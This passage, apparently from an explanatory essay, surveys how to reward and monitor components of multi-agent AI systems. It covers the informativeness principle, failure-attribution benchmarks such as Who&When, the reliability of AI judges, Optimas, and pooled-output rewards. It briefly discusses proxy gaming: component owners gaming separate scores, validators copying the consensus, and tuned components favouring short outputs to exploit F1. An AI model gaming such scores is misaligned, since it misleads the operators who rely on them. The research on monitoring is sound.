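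Their figures on the concentration of stake are more worrying, because cutting scores to the consensus protects honest miners only while honest wallets hold a majority of the stake. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held about 90% of the stake, and in more than half the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets held a majority.

Lui and Sun suggest capping stakes and tying validators' pay more closely to their own trust scores, partly to discourage copying. But a validator's trust score measures its agreement with the consensus, and copiers maximize that score by submitting the consensus they predict. Without effective concealment, tying pay more closely to trust scores would probably increase copiers' pay.

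## What is lost by not looking at the components?

Owners can game separate scores for their components, but a monitor that ignores such scores may have to pay more for the same effort. Holmström's 1979 article on one employer and one worker, the source of the pay model U(w) − V(a), shows that a further signal improves the reward rule exactly when it gives information about effort that the total doesn't. Economists call this the informativeness principle.

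### Which signals are worth having

Let y be the total, z the further signal, and f(y, z; a) the probability of seeing both when the worker's effort is a. The best wage w satisfies

1/U′(w) = λ + μ·f_a(y, z; a)/f(y, z; a),

where f_a is the rate at which that probability changes with effort. The number λ makes the job just worth accepting, and μ gives the worker a reason to make the effort. The wage should depend on z only if the ratio f_a/f does, and it doesn't if

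f(y, z; a) = g(y, z)·h(y; a).

In that case, once the monitor knows the total, the odds of each value of z are the same whatever the effort.

Suppose the retriever finds a good passage for half of all questions. With a good passage, the answer is right 90% of the time if the writer's owner runs a large model and 50% if it runs a small one. With a bad passage, the answer is right 30% of the time either way. The large model costs the owner 6 cents more per question, and the operator can't charge the owner anything. The large model raises overall accuracy from 40% to 60%, so to cover the owner's extra cost, a bonus for right answers has to be 6/0.2 = 30 cents, which costs the operator 18 cents per question on average.

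If the operator can also see whether the passage was good, it can pay the 30 cents only for right answers that followed good passages. These make up 45% of cases with the large model and 25% with the small one. The difference is still 20 points, so the incentive is the same, but the average cost falls to 13.5 cents. Seeing the quality of the passages helps, even though the writer's owner has no influence over it, because it identifies the answers for which the writer's effort mattered.

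Now suppose the extra signal comes from a second grader who marks the same answers and makes a mistake one time in ten. If the operator pays only when both graders mark an answer right, the bonus has to rise to 33.3 cents, and the average cost is again 18 cents. The second mark depends on effort only through the first, so it adds no information about effort.

In Holmström's model the worker dislikes risk, and an informative signal saves money by making pay less risky. When the owner doesn't mind risk but can't pay fines, as in this example, such a signal doesn't always save money. The operator already pays nothing for wrong answers, so learning why an answer was wrong wouldn't lower its costs.

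The total alone is therefore enough if nothing else the monitor could see would add information about effort. This has to hold for each component, which is unlikely when the monitor can read their separate outputs. In Malenfant's game, for example, only the record of look-ups could distinguish teams that succeeded by querying from those that relied on the shortcut. The total is also enough when there is nothing to gain from more information, as with owners who don't mind risk and pay a fixed fee to receive the whole output.

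The principle does not account for the cost of collecting a signal, so Ray's operator has to weigh the price of its paid supervisor. It also assumes the monitor knows how the signal varies with effort.

### Who was at fault?

The message log, the obvious signal in an agent team, is incomplete. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) lists three things that a sub-agent has and its supervisor lacks. The first is the text in the sub-agent's context window, such as the forty passages a retriever read before passing on five. The second is its weights, which an owner can print out but nobody can easily interpret. The third is its reasoning, which the supervisor usually doesn't see, and an agent's explanation of a decision is typically written afterward. An operator that runs its own components can at least record the passages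 and perhaps the reasoning.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tests how much a language model can learn from the log. Its benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs on questions that require research on the web or in files. A program designed the agent teams for 126 of the runs, and the other 58 came from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents. The model must name the agent at fault and the decisive step, which is the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed.

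Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labelling the runs. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels and settled those by discussion.

GPT-4o then judged the runs in three ways. It read the whole log at once, went through it step by step until it saw a mistake, or repeatedly chose which half contained the mistake. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts when the judge knew the right answer to the question, as a monitor that scores the output usually would.

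| Method | Agent, generated teams | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, generated teams | Step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1 | 12.0 | 19.1 | 4.2 |
| Whole log | 54.3 | 55.2 | 12.5 | 5.3 |
| Step by step | 35.2 | 34.5 | 25.5 | 7.0 |
| Halving | 44.1 | 51.7 | 24.0 | 6.9 |

The best method for agents named the right one 53.5% of the time, and the best method for steps found the right one 14.2% of the time, averaged over both kinds of team and over tests with and without the right answer. In the generated teams, reading the whole log found the right step less often than guessing did. Going step by step without the right answer named the right agent in those teams 26.0% of the time, which was also worse than guessing, although the paper states that every method beat guessing on agents. On logs of more than about 90 steps, all three methods found almost no decisive steps.

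Verdicts may still be useful in aggregate. Over the Magentic-One runs, all three methods and the experts blamed the web-browsing agent most often. A monitor that adjusts rewards over thousands of runs depends more on each agent's overall share of the blame than on any single verdict. But agreement on the most-blamed agent in one system is weak evidence that those shares are accurate, because an agent that takes many of the turns would get much of the blame even from an inaccurate method.

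Later methods do better. The best published step accuracies are 52% for the generated teams and 28% for Magentic-One, according to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026). The original step-by-step method still found only 22% to 27% of the decisive steps across all 184 runs when *DeFA* (2026) used it for comparison.

### Are the labels right?

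A judge can score well on such a benchmark without reading anything if the labelled steps tend to fall in the same place. Naagarajan and Streif therefore compare each method with rules that always name the first, middle or last step. On Who&When, naming the first step is right 16% of the time for the generated teams, and naming the last is right 12% of the time for Magentic-One. The best recent methods clearly beat these rules, but the best original result for Magentic-One was 8.8%, lower than always naming the last step.

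The problem was much worse in their own collection of failed runs, in which an agent handles airline and retail customers. On three of the five sets of runs they tested, always naming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time. The agent had usually stopped and handed the customer to a person, and by convention the label went to the step where it gave up. When Naagarajan and Streif used replay to look for an action that had made the goal unreachable, they found one in only 66 of 596 failures. In other benchmarks and with other agents, the share ranged from 0% to 87%.

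The other 530 failures could still have had a cause. Under Who&When's definition, giving up could be the decisive step, since carrying on might have led to success. But a judge trained on such labels could learn to attribute failures to whichever component acts last, which in the question-answering system is always the checker.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that no label made by reading a finished log can separate what caused a failure from what merely accompanied it. People seem to find it easier to judge each step by itself than to pick the decisive one. According to *CatchBench* (2026), the annotators of another benchmark agreed 89.1% of the time on whether a step was correct, neutral or incorrect. However, an incorrect step doesn't necessarily change the result.

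Who&When Pro, a 2026 successor with 12,326 failed runs, gets its labels by experiment. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark inserts an error into a successful run and keeps the case only if the run then fails. This gives much better evidence of cause, but inserted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the benchmark's single-agent runs because methods already get nearly all of them right. *BLADE* (2026) also had to remove leftover construction data that showed where the errors were.

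Replays can go wrong too. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no method of this kind, including Who&When Pro's, that reported how closely its restored runs matched the originals. They saved 24 states of a simulated environment whose tools fail at random, restored each one and continued with a fixed set of actions. At a 5% failure rate, 9 of the 24 restored runs differed from the original, and at 20%, 20 did. The saved copies omitted the position in the random number sequence, and restoring that too removed every difference. The final grade did not change in any of these runs, so the experiment doesn't show that such mismatches distort credit based on the total.

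### When a judge is worse than the total

A monitor can always ignore a bad signal, so a judge is harmful only if the monitor relies on it too much. Suppose again that the system is right 85% of the time when the checker reads the passages closely and 75% when it skims them. A judge inspects each check and correctly tells close reading from skimming with probability q. The monitor tries both behaviours equally often, and the measured difference between them needs to be about twice its standard error.

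| Signal | True difference | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Total score | 10 points | 250 |
| Judge, right 70% of the time | 40 points | 21 |
| Judge, right 53% of the time | 6 points | 1,100 |

The judge is less noisy than the total score only if it is right more than about 56% of the time. This threshold is lower when the component has less effect on the result. For example, if close reading raised accuracy by only two points, a judge that was right 52% of the time would be less noisy than the total score.

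These figures assume that the judge's mistakes are random. A consistent bias is more dangerous. If the judge approves 70% of close readings but 75% of skimmed checks, because the skimmed ones sound more confident, more runs only reinforce the monitor's wrong conclusion that skimming is better. The total score is noisy, but with enough runs it favours close reading.

*OPTIMAS* (Wu, Sarthi and colleagues, 2025) measured how well GPT-4o ranks the outputs of components in five systems. Given twenty examples, GPT-4o scored pairs of outputs, one of which led to a higher score for the whole system on average. It scored that output higher 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected by chance.

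### Training a score on the final result

Wu and colleagues' own method, Optimas, takes a middle course between judging the components directly and relying on the total. It trains a separate score for each component to rank that component's outputs as the final result would. For component k with input x, the score r_k should satisfy

r_k(x, y⁺) ≥ r_k(x, y⁻) ⇒ E[R | x, y⁺] ≥ E[R | x, y⁻]

for any two outputs y⁺ and y⁻. Here R is the total score, and E averages over the random behaviour of the components that come after k.

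To train the retriever's score, the program runs the system up to the retriever and samples two sets of passages. It has the writer and the checker finish the job several times from each set, then labels the set with the higher average total as the better one. The score learns from many such pairs by minimizing

−log σ(r_k(x, y⁺) − r_k(x, y⁻)),

where y⁺ is now the better output and σ is a function that turns the difference into a probability. C3 also reruns the later components, but it uses the results directly as credit. Optimas uses them to train a score that can then rate new outputs without running the rest of the system.

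After this first stage, the program repeatedly picks a component at random and adjusts it to raise that component's own score. It may change a prompt, the weights, a numerical setting or the choice of model. It keeps a change only if the total score also improves on a small set of test questions.

Each score depends on the rest of the system, so it becomes outdated when another component changes. If a change makes the writer work better with short passages, the retriever's score may still be higher for long ones. The checker's score also has to cover corrections to a kind of draft that wasn't in its training data. After each change, Optimas therefore updates the scores using a small batch of newly sampled pairs and some older ones, without retraining from scratch.

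| Task | Before tuning | Best other tuning method | Optimas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product recommendation (accuracy) | 21.2 | 21.9 | 24.2 |
| Medical questions (accuracy) | 57.5 | 67.9 | 69.1 |
| Biomedical search (rank score) | 40.7 | 41.4 | 50.5 |
| Multi-step questions (F1) | 33.8 | 44.9 | 50.5 |
| Writing code (pass rate) | 36.7 | 35.7 | 38.9 |

Wu and colleagues report that Optimas achieves an average relative gain of 11.92% over the best alternative. But for product recommendation they compare it with the untuned system, although another method did slightly better, and for code they compare it with a method that did worse than no tuning. Using the strongest alternative for every task, the average gain is 10.6%. Optimas ran the whole system an average of about 710 times per task, slightly fewer than the two main rival methods.

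The trained scores ranked pairs correctly 78% of the time on average, ranging from 65% on the medical questions to 91% on code. The alignment condition therefore holds only approximately, so the final check on the total matters. When Wu and colleagues deliberately used less accurate scores to tune a component, the total usually improved less.

Any flaw in the total score also carries over to the component scores. On the multi-step questions, the component that writes the answer came to get higher scores for short outputs, because F1 penalizes extra words. Each score only ranks one component's outputs for the same input. This is suitable for training components, but it can't show whether the retriever contributed more than the writer, so it isn't suitable for dividing money among the components' owners.

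Wu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the process settles at a point where no change to a single component would raise the total score. As with difference rewards, that score may be lower than the best the system could achieve.

### Separate rewards for pooled outputs

Optimas looks at each component to improve the measured total. Rewarding components separately can sometimes also give a designer a result they want but can't express with the available criteria. Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan (2026), in *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems*, study a designer who runs several copies of one model, rewards each copy separately and pools their outputs.

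An output is a list of amounts, x_1 to x_M, of different characteristics. The designer can reward only a few coarse features,

F_j = f_j(α_j1·x_1 + … + α_jM·x_M),

where each f_j is an increasing function and the weights α are zero or more. Each copy has a budget for the sum of its amounts and chooses the output with the highest reward. It may also have limits, such as being unable to produce one characteristic without another.

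Suppose the designer wants a reading list that is half complexity theory and half macroeconomics, but can reward only "computer science theory" and "economics". Papers on mechanism design (the mathematics of auctions and similar rules) count 0.6 towards each. The desired list scores 0.5 on both features, while a list of only mechanism design papers scores 0.6 on both, so any reward that rises with the two features favours the wrong list. But if one copy of the model is rewarded only for computer science theory and another only for economics, the first will list complexity theory and the second macroeconomics, which together make the desired list. Rewarding both copies for the features of the combined list wouldn't work, because mechanism design would again score higher.

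In general, the designer can obtain an output from a single copy if and only if no feasible change would save budget without lowering any feature. Otherwise, the copy could make that change and use the saved budget to increase its reward.

The paper calls the reading-list case support expansion, because the pooled output has characteristics that each copy's output lacks. Pooling can help in two other ways, both of which keep only what the copies' outputs have in common:

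- Feasibility expansion gets around a limit of the model. Suppose a copy can't produce any of a good characteristic without at least as much of two bad ones combined. One copy produces the good one with the first bad one, and another produces it with the second. Their common part is the good characteristic alone, which neither copy could produce.
- Binding set contraction gets around the reward. Here a copy could produce the good characteristic alone, but the coarse features reward it for adding bad ones, up to some limit. Two copies that add different bad ones again have only the good one in common.

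Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan prove that, whatever the features, pooling can give the designer something new only if it works in at least one of these ways. Feasibility expansion is always enough, but the other two must meet a stricter condition, which the paper also states exactly. It follows that if the models have no limits, keeping only the common part of their outputs never helps, but adding the outputs together still can.

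The reading-list example was tested on GPT-4o-mini with prompts that could only include or exclude the two broad topics. The combined list was 43% complexity theory and 47% macroeconomics. The closest single prompt tried produced 74% complexity theory and no macroeconomics. Two similar tests of the common-part methods found smaller differences. In one, 39% of the papers listed by the best single prompt for blockchain papers were about distributed systems, compared with 22% in the common part of two lists.

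In the reading-list test, the same model wrote the titles and classified them, so the test measures the mix of topics, not whether the papers were good or even real. The advantage of separate rewards also depended on the coarse prompts. When a single prompt could name complexity theory and macroeconomics directly, one copy returned a list split about evenly between them.
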